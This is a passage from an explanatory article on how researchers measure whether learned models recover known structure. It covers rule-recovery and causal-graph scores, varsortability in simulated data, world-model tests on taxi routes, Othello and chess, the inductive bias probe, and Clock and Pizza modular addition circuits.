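| | RRL | 95.3% | 101.0 | 0% |
| | Decision diagram | 66.7% | 16.6 | 20% |

On the MONK's problem, RRL had the highest F1 but found none of the 15 true rules, while the Neural Logic Network predicted much worse and found about eight.

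A third score, the proportion of excess rules, is the number of learned rules that are not in the true list, divided by the length of that list. The Neural Logic Network learned between ten and eleven wrong rules on the MONK's problem, where the true list has 15 rules, so its score is about 71%. Perreault and colleagues report only 24%, but that matches the 3.6 rules the network had beyond the expected 15, so it does not count wrong rules that replaced right ones.

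RRL's score of zero also does not necessarily mean that it missed the true structure. Suppose a model gives a robot 3 points for each attribute that has its first value, subtracts 2 points for each pair of such attributes, and answers "yes" if the total is above 3.5. With two such attributes, the total is 6 − 2 = 4. With one it is 3, with three it is 9 − 6 = 3, and with any other number it is zero or less. This model is right about all 432 robots, but its 21 small rules include none of the 15 on the list. RRL did not learn exactly this model, since it made some errors, but its rules were also short, averaging about two conditions each. A rule recovery score depends on how somebody chose to write down the true rule, so a model that expresses it differently can score zero even if it classifies every case correctly.

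Sometimes the learned rules differ from the true ones in meaning as well as notation. In an early trial on tic-tac-toe, the Neural Logic Network reached perfect accuracy. It had learned the rules for the three rows and three columns, but for the diagonals it had learned that × wins if a diagonal contains no ○. That rule happened to be right for the finished games in the data, but it would count an empty board as a win for ×.

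### Giving credit for nearly correct rules

Exact matching is especially harsh when rules contain numbers, so Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026) used a graded score in *What Comes Next and Why*. Their program, RULES, learns to predict the next event in a sequence. One of its rules might be that event C is likely to come next if event A happened 10 to 20 minutes ago and event B 2 to 4 minutes ago.

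They compare two conditions by dividing the overlap of their time windows by the total time that the windows cover together. If the events differ, the similarity is zero. To compare one rule with another, they take each condition in the first rule, find its best match in the second, and average the results. They then multiply by the overlap between the predicted events. For two sets of rules,

sim(R₁, R₂) = the average, over the rules in R₁, of the similarity to the best match in R₂.

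The similarity score depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose the true rule is the one above, and the program learns only that C is likely if A happened 10 to 15 minutes ago. The learned condition covers half of the true window, so the similarity of the learned rule to the true one is 0.5. When the true rule is compared to the learned one, the condition on A scores 0.5 and the condition on B scores zero, so the average is 0.25. The first score, like precision, falls when the learned rule includes conditions that the true rule lacks, and the second, like recall, falls when the learned rule leaves out true conditions.

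For each test, Bauerschmidt and colleagues drew 20 random rules with up to eight conditions each, and hid them in about a thousand sequences of 96 to 128 events. The rules that RULES learned closely matched true ones, but the true rules had less close matches among the learned ones. The program often replaced a long list of conditions with a shorter one, and it occasionally missed a rule. Recovery depended mostly on how reliably the predicted event followed the conditions, and much less on how many random events the researchers mixed in.

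They also ran the program on ten datasets of random events. It returned no rules after they selected the best of four training runs for each dataset. Few studies of real data can make this useful check, because it requires certainty that there is nothing to find. But the main test favoured RULES in one way, because the researchers drew the true rules from exactly the family that the program can express.

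### Formulas and causal graphs

Researchers in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that describes numerical data, face the same problem. Their benchmarks include data from known formulas, and they score exact recovery of the formula separately from fit, because a wrong formula can fit extremely well. Suppose the data come from y = sin(x), with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and a program returns y = x − x³/6. The fit has an R² above 0.9999999. But at x = 3, the true value is about 0.14 and the formula gives −1.5.

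A test of exact recovery must also accept different ways of writing the same formula, such as 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2. Computer algebra can handle this by simplifying the difference between the learned and true formulas and checking whether it is zero. The test is still pass or fail, so a formula that is wrong in one small term fails just as a completely wrong one does.

For causal relationships, the structure is usually a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The standard score is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one.

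| Learned graph | Changes needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C, plus A → C | Remove one arrow | 1 |
| A ← B → C | Reverse one arrow | 1 |
| A ← B ← C | Reverse two arrows | 2 |
| No arrows | Add two arrows | 2 |

The first two graphs have the same distance, but the first is more useful. An analyst can still use it to predict the effect of changing A correctly, because the data will show that the extra arrow has no strength. An analyst who uses the second graph will wrongly predict that changing A does not affect B. A different score, the structural intervention distance, measures how well a graph predicts the effects of such changes.

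Like the true graph, the second and third graphs imply that A and C are related, but that A carries no further information about C once we know B. Without extra assumptions, we cannot tell the three apart from passive observation, however many examples we have. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class. Researchers often measure the distance between classes as well as between individual graphs, to avoid penalising a method for failing to distinguish graphs within the same class.

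Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) tested programs that generate artificial medical records in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*. They trained four generative models on the records of 50,000 simulated adults, whose ages, illnesses and test results came from a known causal graph. All four models reproduced the distributions of the individual variables. But when the researchers ran the same causal discovery program on the original records and the models' imitations, the resulting graphs differed by a median of 16 arrows for the best model and 32 for the worst. Some of that difference may come from the discovery program's own errors, because the researchers used the graph it found in the original records as the reference, not the known causal graph.

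### When a simulation gives the answer away

Simulated data can contain shortcuts too, so knowing its true structure does not guarantee a fair test. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) reports a serious shortcut in simulated DAGs (directed acyclic graphs, whose arrows never form a loop). Several recent methods had recovered causal graphs from simulated data remarkably well, even where theory gave little reason to expect it.

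In these simulations, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. If A is the only cause of B, with weight w, then

Var(B) = w²·Var(A) + Var(noise in B).

B therefore has a larger variance than A unless w is small enough to offset the added noise. Variance tends to increase along a chain of causes. If every weight is 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variables in a chain of four have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Sorting the variables by variance then gives their causal order.

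Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers their whole causal order, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance. Researchers commonly drew the weights of causal links at random, with sizes between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of such weights are larger than 1, which guarantees that variance increases along a simple link, and the added noise makes an increase likely for many of the others. In their simulations, varsortability averaged more than 0.94.

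To see how much this helped, the team wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and then uses regression to select which earlier variables affect each later one. It performed as well as the leading methods NOTEARS and GOLEM. The team then rescaled every variable to have a variance of 1. After that, the simple method could only order the variables at random, and the methods based on squared error, including NOTEARS, did far worse than before.

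The dependence on scale is a practical problem, because converting a length from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing its causes. Even when cause and effect are measured in the same units, the effect may vary less than the cause. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from their target. A method that relies on variance can still be justified if there are independent reasons to think that the scale of the data reflects the causal order.

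Some clues to causal direction remain after rescaling. In the chain of four variables, the correlations between neighbours are about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, because each later variable gets a larger share of its variance from its cause than from its own noise. Rescaling doesn't change these correlations, and Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this pattern can identify the direction of a chain more often than chance. They recommend that researchers report varsortability and include a simple sorting method in every comparison. Like training a text-only model on questions about images, this tests how well a method can do using only the suspected clue.

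### Do the results carry over to real data?

The usual objection to artificial datasets is that they are too clean and simple to show much about real ones. In *Generative and reproducible benchmarks for comprehensive evaluation of machine learning classifiers*, Orzechowski and Moore (2021) partly agree. They point out that knowing the ground truth helps explain why a method succeeds or fails, but it may be impossible to know whether simulated patterns resemble those in real data.

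Their own benchmark, DIGEN, also shows how much the results depend on the designer's choices. It has 40 mathematical functions that each turn ten random numbers into a yes-or-no label. A search program chose the functions by looking for ones on which one learning method did well and another did badly. As intended, no method wins on all 40. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding out what kind of function defeats a given method, but a method's average score on it is a poor guide to how often that method will win on real data.

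The later results for RULES strengthen the objection. The program recovered most of the hidden structure in artificial sequences, but it predicted only 34% of events correctly in records from a rolling mill, compared with 71% for a transformer. On Amazon purchases, RULES predicted 7% correctly and the transformer 18%. On a third dataset, Commits, both predicted about 20%. The rules the program found in the mill's records may be correct, but much of what was predictable there evidently did not take a form it could learn.

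Defenders of artificial data reply that we have no reason to trust a method on real data if it cannot find the known structure of artificial data. This argument is persuasive when the artificial task contains a difficulty that real users will meet. A causal discovery method that gives a different graph when the units change has a flaw that matters for almost any real dataset. But someone choosing a method for medical records could reasonably ignore ID3's failure on the second MONK's problem, because few practical tasks depend on exactly two of six attributes having a particular value.

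The reply also justifies only distrusting a method that fails on simulated data, not trusting one that succeeds, because the successful method may have relied on a feature of the simulation that is absent from real data. This happened with variance. In real measurements of proteins in cells, Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of only 0.57, and the methods that had performed best on simulated data no longer did so consistently.

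Researchers can make artificial datasets more realistic by building a known rule into real images. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured real handwritten digits, and Teney and colleagues combined real pictures into collages. The inputs kept much of their natural variety, while the researchers controlled which cues predicted the label. But a planted cue such as a solid colour may be much easier to learn than natural cues, and a model's reliance on it may then exaggerate how readily the model would use a subtler one.

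Another approach is to measure the suspected clue in both simulated and real data, as Reisach and colleagues did. The difference between 0.94 in their simulations and 0.57 in the protein data is direct evidence that the two differed in the respect that mattered. They could calculate the protein figure only because the proteins' causal relationships were already largely known. In most real datasets these relationships are not known that well, but an analyst can still rescale the variables and check whether a method's conclusions change.

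## Measuring recovery from a model's behaviour

Researchers can compare a decision tree's rule with the true one because the rule is explicit, but a neural network gives only answers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed using those answers to measure how well a model has recovered the structure. Their tests are ones a model is unlikely to pass unless it treats the right inputs as equivalent.

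Vafa and colleagues study models that predict the next token in a sequence, where a token is one move in a game or one turn in a taxi ride. This is a form of classification, with the sequence so far as the input and the next token as the label. Several tokens are usually legal at each step, so the standard measure of accuracy is how often the model's most probable next token is legal. They call this the next-token test.

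### States and the continuations that separate them

They assume that the sequences come from a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, one of which is the starting state. A table gives the next state for each combination of state and token, or marks the combination as illegal. In a board game, the states are positions and the tokens are moves. The legal continuations depend only on the current state, so two games that reach the same position have the same legal continuations.

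The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, implies that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Someone who can see only which continuations a model allows can therefore, in principle, work out which histories it treats as the same.

Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence, it can generate all the legal continuations and no others. They proved that this is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, which means giving positive probability to every legal next token and zero to every illegal one. A single token is itself a continuation, so a model that recovers the automaton must get every next token right. Conversely, a continuation is legal exactly when each of its tokens is legal at the point where it occurs, so a model that gets every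 next token right also gets every continuation right.

This equivalence justifies the next-token test only for perfect models. A model can score almost perfectly on next tokens and still be far from recovering the automaton. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4 that has seven columns and n rows. Players take turns dropping a disc into any column with room and continue until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column.

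A model could ignore the game and always give each column a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, and it is full in only one of those 1,001 cases. All seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the states. Every move is legal in those states, so the model gives a valid move in more than 99% of states even though its predictions contain no information about the board.

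The next-token test does not detect this because most pairs of states in this game have the same legal next moves. For example, a disc can be dropped into a column that holds 400 discs or one that holds 600. The legal moves differ only after another 400 discs have been dropped into each, which fills the second column.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They define the boundary between two states as the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, each ending at the first token that is illegal from the second. A model's boundary between two histories is the set of continuations it accepts after the first history but not after the second. Because a trained network gives every token a nonzero probability, they count a continuation as accepted only if each of its tokens has a probability above a threshold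 ε, usually 0.01.

They then compare the two boundaries:

boundary precision = the share of the model's boundary that is really legal after the first history and illegal after the second

boundary recall = the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

Compression precision is the average boundary precision over pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary for these pairs is empty, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. Distinction precision and distinction recall are the average boundary precision and boundary recall over pairs that lead to different states.

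A tiny version of Connect-4 shows how the three scores work. It has two columns, A and B, each with room for two discs. After move A, column B has room for two discs, but after move B it has room for only one more. The true boundary between these states contains three continuations, BB, ABB and BAB, because each puts two more discs in column B. The histories AB and BA lead to the same state.

| Model | Compression precision (AB and BA) | Distinction precision (A and B) | Distinction recall (A and B) |
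|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Allows every move | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Forbids only a third move in a row in the same column | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The model that allows every move treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression but zero distinction recall. The third model separates BB correctly, since BB after B would make three in a row, but it misses ABB and BAB. It also fails on compression, because it accepts AA after the history AB and rejects it after BA. AA is illegal in both cases, but only the inconsistency lowers the score. A good score on one measure is therefore weak evidence of recovery without good scores on the others.

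### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used New York taxi rides from early 2014. Vafa and colleagues matched the start and end of each ride to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. They wrote each ride as a sequence of tokens giving the origin, the destination, the compass directions and an end marker. Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million.

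The taxi data contain only each trip's endpoints, so the researchers had to generate the routes. They made one training set from shortest paths (2.9 million sequences), another from shortest paths on maps with randomly added traffic (31 million), and a third from random walks (91 million). For each set, they trained transformers from scratch and kept the one with the best held-out performance. The models they kept had 89 million parameters for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for each of the other two sets.

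All three models were excellent by ordinary standards. When given pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, they produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

To measure compression, the researchers picked a random state, generated two random routes of equal length to it, and sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one of the routes. The pair failed if any token in any continuation had a probability of 0.01 or less after the other route. They also tested the models with detours. At each turn, they had a fixed probability of replacing the model's choice with a random legal move that kept the destination reachable.

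| Training routes | Next-token test | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

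The three models were indistinguishable on the next-token test, but the random-walk model did far better than the other two on both the new scores and the detours. Checking longer continuations was essential, because with continuations of only one token, the random-walk model's compression precision was 100% instead of 50%.

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. Its test routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly 32% of them would have included at least one detour. The drop of 30 percentage points is close to that figure, which suggests that a single detour nearly always made the route fail.

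One would expect this from training on shortest paths, because they never include a car that has just left the shortest path and so do not determine what the model should do next. Training on shortest paths also makes the new scores harder to interpret. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so its distinction recall would be lower even if it could identify every street. The detours are better evidence because they show the model producing turns that do not exist.

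Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. They kept the real intersections and drew every real street used in 6,400 generated routes. When a route used a street that does not exist, they added the false street that allowed the largest number of the route's following turns, within limits on its length and on the number of streets at an intersection. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

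As a control, the researchers took correct routes, introduced random wrong turns at the model's error rate, and drew the map again. This map was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes, so the model's errors were not random. But the control does not rule out systematic errors, which could occur if the model has the right streets but sometimes confuses one intersection with another.

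### Othello and seating puzzles

The same scores can also show that a model has recovered a structure. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two existing models of Othello, a game played with discs on a 64-square board. One model was trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two had performed similarly on earlier tests, including the next-token test.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 10% random detours |
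|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The model trained on synthetic data agreed almost fully with the rules on legal moves, at least on these tests. As with the taxis, broader training data gave a better result, probably because expert players avoid many legal positions.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on a puzzle about three people and three seats. The tokens are statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different sets of statements allowed the same arrangements, GPT-4 often accepted a next statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Across all eight models, compression precision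 ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

These results are dated, since the newest of the eight models is from 2024 and current models are far better at logical puzzles. The test was small, with 100 samples per model, and it relied on asking each model whether a statement was possible because the researchers had no access to the probabilities. Later work has mostly studied the maps and games instead.

### Later results on the taxi models

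Some of the low compression came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. They compared ordinary training with three methods that add another task. Two also train the network to predict several tokens ahead, either separately or jointly. The third, their own, also trains it to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next token.

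| Training method | Next-token test | Compression | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens, separately | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens, jointly | 100% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next internal state | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

Ordinary training now gave a compression score of 0.65 and 85% under detours, up from 0.50 and 74% in the original experiment. The table also shows that compression is an imperfect guide to robustness. Predicting several tokens jointly halved the compression score relative to ordinary training, but the model scored slightly higher under detours.

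One reason is that the compression test is strict. A pair of routes fails if any token in 30 continuations falls below the threshold. If each continuation has 50 turns, the pair has 1,500 chances to fail. Assuming failures are independent, a failure rate of one turn in 2,200 would lower the score to about 0.5.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found direct evidence that the length of the journey affects compression. Using the original random-walk model, they took 60 pairs of 12-turn routes, each pair ending at the same intersection, and changed only the destination. When the destination was one to four turns away, compression was 0.983 and the continuations had 0.06 illegal turns per thousand. When it was 61 to 99 turns away, compression was 0.167 and illegal turns rose to 9.18 per thousand.

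Moving the destination should not have made so much difference if the model had failed to recognise that two routes ended in the same place. In a separate set of 146 pairs, Beckmann and colleagues could also read the correct shared intersection from the model's activations after each route, including for the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. They argue that the model has an accurate map but loses track of its position on long journeys, which were rare in its training data. Vafa and colleagues had concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

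The model has not recovered the automaton under the definition based on continuations, because it accepts illegal turns after some legal routes. But a low compression score does not show which part of the process went wrong, and it is poor evidence that the model has no map. Beckmann and colleagues found much weaker traces of the intersections in the shortest-path models, which is consistent with those models' poor scores.

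### The probability threshold

The scores also depend on the threshold ε. Vafa and colleagues recalculated them for several values of ε, using smaller samples than in the main experiment. These are the figures for the random-walk model.

| ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
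| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Lowering the threshold makes the model accept more continuations, which hides inconsistencies between equivalent histories but eventually also hides real differences between states. No threshold makes all three scores perfect, as Vafa and colleagues point out, but at 0.0001 they are all fairly high, and someone who saw only that row would probably call the model a good approximation with some faults. The theory does not determine which threshold is right. The comparison between models is more reliable, since the random-walk model was clearly the best at 0.01 and 0.0001, and also when the researchers accepted tokens by rank or cumulative probability, apart from a few individual scores.

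A tester can avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model would make. Balogh and Jelasity did this for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. To look for counterexamples, they had an adversary play white. At each turn, the adversary chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The method requires a way to check which moves are legal, but not a finite automaton.

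They used four training methods to train 24 transformers on six collections of chess games, three of random games and three of games by skilled players or chess programs. None of the models was sound. The adversary forced the models trained on random games into an illegal move in at least 97% of games.

How often a model fails depends greatly on how hard the tester tries to make it fail. One model, trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when white played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. This rose to 67% when white played random legal moves and 97% against the adversary. The first condition is closest to a test on familiar data, while playing against the adversary is closer to a test of full agreement.

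Training on random games also did not always produce a better model, although the taxi and Othello results might suggest that it does. Against an opponent playing random legal moves, the corresponding model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11% of games. It had more training data, and it may also have won sooner, leaving fewer chances to make an illegal move.

Soundness is weaker than recovery, because a model can be sound without allowing every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity accept this limit partly because of a classic result that, in general, no method can learn the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone, even for finite automata. Their test also detects faults better than it measures them, because one illegal move in a game counts as a failure whether the model has learned the wrong rule for knights or has the position of one pawn wrong after 60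 moves.

### The inductive bias probe

All of these tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. In 2025, in the same study that produced the five force formulas, Vafa and colleagues proposed examining how a model learns new tasks instead. Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests whether a model generalises from a few new examples in a way consistent with the true states, as it should if it has learned them. Despite its name, the probe does not read the model's activations.

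In the simplest version, the tester flips a coin to label each state 0 or 1. Every sequence gets the label of the state it leads to. The tester fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a small sample of labelled sequences and records its predictions for other sequences. The tester then repeats the process with new coin flips, starting from the original model each time. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

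Let φ(x) be the true state that sequence x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the model's prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probe has two scores, averaged over datasets and over pairs of sequences x and x′:

R-IB = the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

R-IB measures whether a model makes the same prediction for sequences that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for sequences that lead to different states. In the small Connect-4 game, the sequences AB and BA should always receive the same prediction, while AB and AA should receive different ones in about half the datasets. Even a perfect learner would therefore have a raw D-IB of about 0.5, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. A model that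 always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

One test of the probe compared five kinds of network on a walk along a line with five positions, where a move is illegal only if it goes past either end. Every network's most probable move was legal 100% of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

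The results for Othello are more puzzling. The transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on three new questions about the board, then did the same with an identical network that had no previous training on Othello, and compared the two.

| Measure | No earlier training | Trained to predict Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D-IB | 0.84 | 0.62 |
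| Accuracy: which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves did not improve the probe's scores, but it greatly improved results on the other three measures, all of which depend on the state of the board. The probe evidently misses some of what the transformer learned about the board. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on the new questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they compared only a handful of networks.

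A plausible explanation for the low D-IB is that the networks tended to treat two positions alike if they had the same legal next moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for different positions with the same legal moves and 0.63 for positions with different ones. Another network, fine-tuned to output the whole board, often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Training a network to predict only the next move has the same weakness as the next-token test, because it provides little direct training signal for separating positions whose legal moves differ only several moves later.

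### Predicting forces from orbits

For orbits, the states and labels are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues measured how close the predictions for two inputs were instead of counting matching predictions. They did this across many fine-tuned copies of the model and compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly. If the model generalises from the true state, pairs of inputs that get similar predictions from the oracle should also get similar predictions from the model.

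The model was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. In Newton's mechanics, a solar system's state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of this state. After fine-tuning, the model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones, despite its near-perfect forecasts of the planets' positions.

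The table lists the five formulas that the researchers found by symbolic regression after fine-tuning the same model to predict forces. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula found |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
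| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

When the researchers gave the true state to an oracle that copied its answers from the two most similar training examples, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples. The search could therefore find the law, and the examples contained enough information for it to do so.

The search returns the best short expression it can find for any set of numbers. If the numbers follow no simple law, the expression will be odd and will change from sample to sample, so the formulas should not be taken as descriptions of what the network computes. The experiment does show that the fine-tuned outputs did not follow Newton's law, or any other single law that the search could find. The original network's design was partly responsible, since Liu and colleagues later changed it and obtained accurate internal representations of force.

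Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2025 that newer models have since surpassed. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked it to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the test measured how well the models could guess the task as much as how well they could apply physics.

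### Choosing the states and the datasets

The inductive bias probe's scores depend on how many examples the tester includes in each dataset. For the Othello transformer, R-IB fell from 0.86 with 10 examples to 0.58 with 500, while D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. With few examples, the fine-tuned model probably gives most inputs the same answer, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. The tester must also choose which functions of the state to use as labels. With coin-flip labels, every two states count as equally different, so a model does not score higher for placing similar boards close together. This may be why the probe did not detect the transformer's advantage on the three questions about the board.

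More fundamentally, the tester has to specify the states, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge for both of their methods. This is easy for a street map or a board game, but for a photograph or a patient's medical record, nobody has a complete list of states or a way to generate two different histories that certainly lead to the same state. The result can also depend on which states the tester chooses. For example, an orbit predictor that has learned the shape of each planet's ellipse may score low on a probe built on Newton's masses and velocities.

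Even perfect scores on compression and distinction would not establish matching parts, since they depend only on inputs and outputs.

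## Measuring recovery from a model's internal representations

To find out whether a model has parts that match the structure of its data, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers its units compute on the way to an answer. Two networks can give the same answer to every possible question but use different methods, and researchers can sometimes see the difference in their activations.

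### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap round to 0 after 58. There are only 3,481 possible questions. The two networks they studied most closely were both 100% accurate and represented the numbers as points on circles.

Adding 8 and 6 on an ordinary clock face, which gives 2, shows how the methods differ. The 8 is at 240° and the 6 is at 180°. The first method, called Clock, adds these angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of the 2. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that weighs its inputs against one another.

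In the other network, the researchers had replaced attention with constant weights. This network used a method they call Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, and doubling this gives 420°, or 60° again. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

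Each network gives every candidate answer c a score and chooses the highest. If w is the angle between successive numbers on a circle, the scores for a + b are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are largest when c is the right answer, but the Pizza score is also multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer gets a Pizza score of zero. Using several circles with different spacings solves this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

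The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The scores therefore gave a clue to the method, but accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Many networks used neither method. Zhong and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with various widths and attention strengths, and only about a third of those that reached 100% accuracy placed the numbers on circles.

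*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the sum down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together leave only one. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. This account is compatible with the one that treats Clock and Pizza as different algorithms, because the two describe the networks in different amounts of detail. A claim that a network's parts match those of an algorithm therefore needs to specify how detailed the match is.

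### One picture from two networks

Internal differences between networks may matter more when somebody changes the networks. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input.

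The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and made mutated copies of the networks behind the ones they liked. The researchers rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, in the usual way to produce the same picture.

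Drawing each unit's activation as a separate picture shows how the two networks differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are patchy and show no clear symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture haphazardly.

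The trained network might have equally tidy variables but spread each of them over many units. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed many weights at once, in random directions, which should not favour either arrangement. Again, only the bred skull varied in meaningful ways.

The comparison covers only three pictures, and it probably favours breeding. Visitors chose among mutated copies for many generations, so networks that mutated well had an advantage, whereas training rewarded only an exact copy of the picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may have the same disorder. In one of their examples, GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. Current models do not make such mistakes. The researchers reply that the disorder could remain after the mistakes disappear. That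 is possible, but then no one could test the idea from a model's answers alone.

### Scoring a match to latent factors

Researchers can inspect a small network by looking at pictures of its units, but they need a score to compare many models. If a program generated the data, they know its latent factors, the variables that determine each example without appearing in it directly. They can then score a model by how closely its internal variables match these factors.

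Suppose a program draws balls of varying size and horizontal position, choosing the two independently, and a network trained on the pictures has two internal variables, u and v. To find the mean correlation coefficient, a tester correlates each variable with each factor:

| | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| v | 0.6 | −0.8 |

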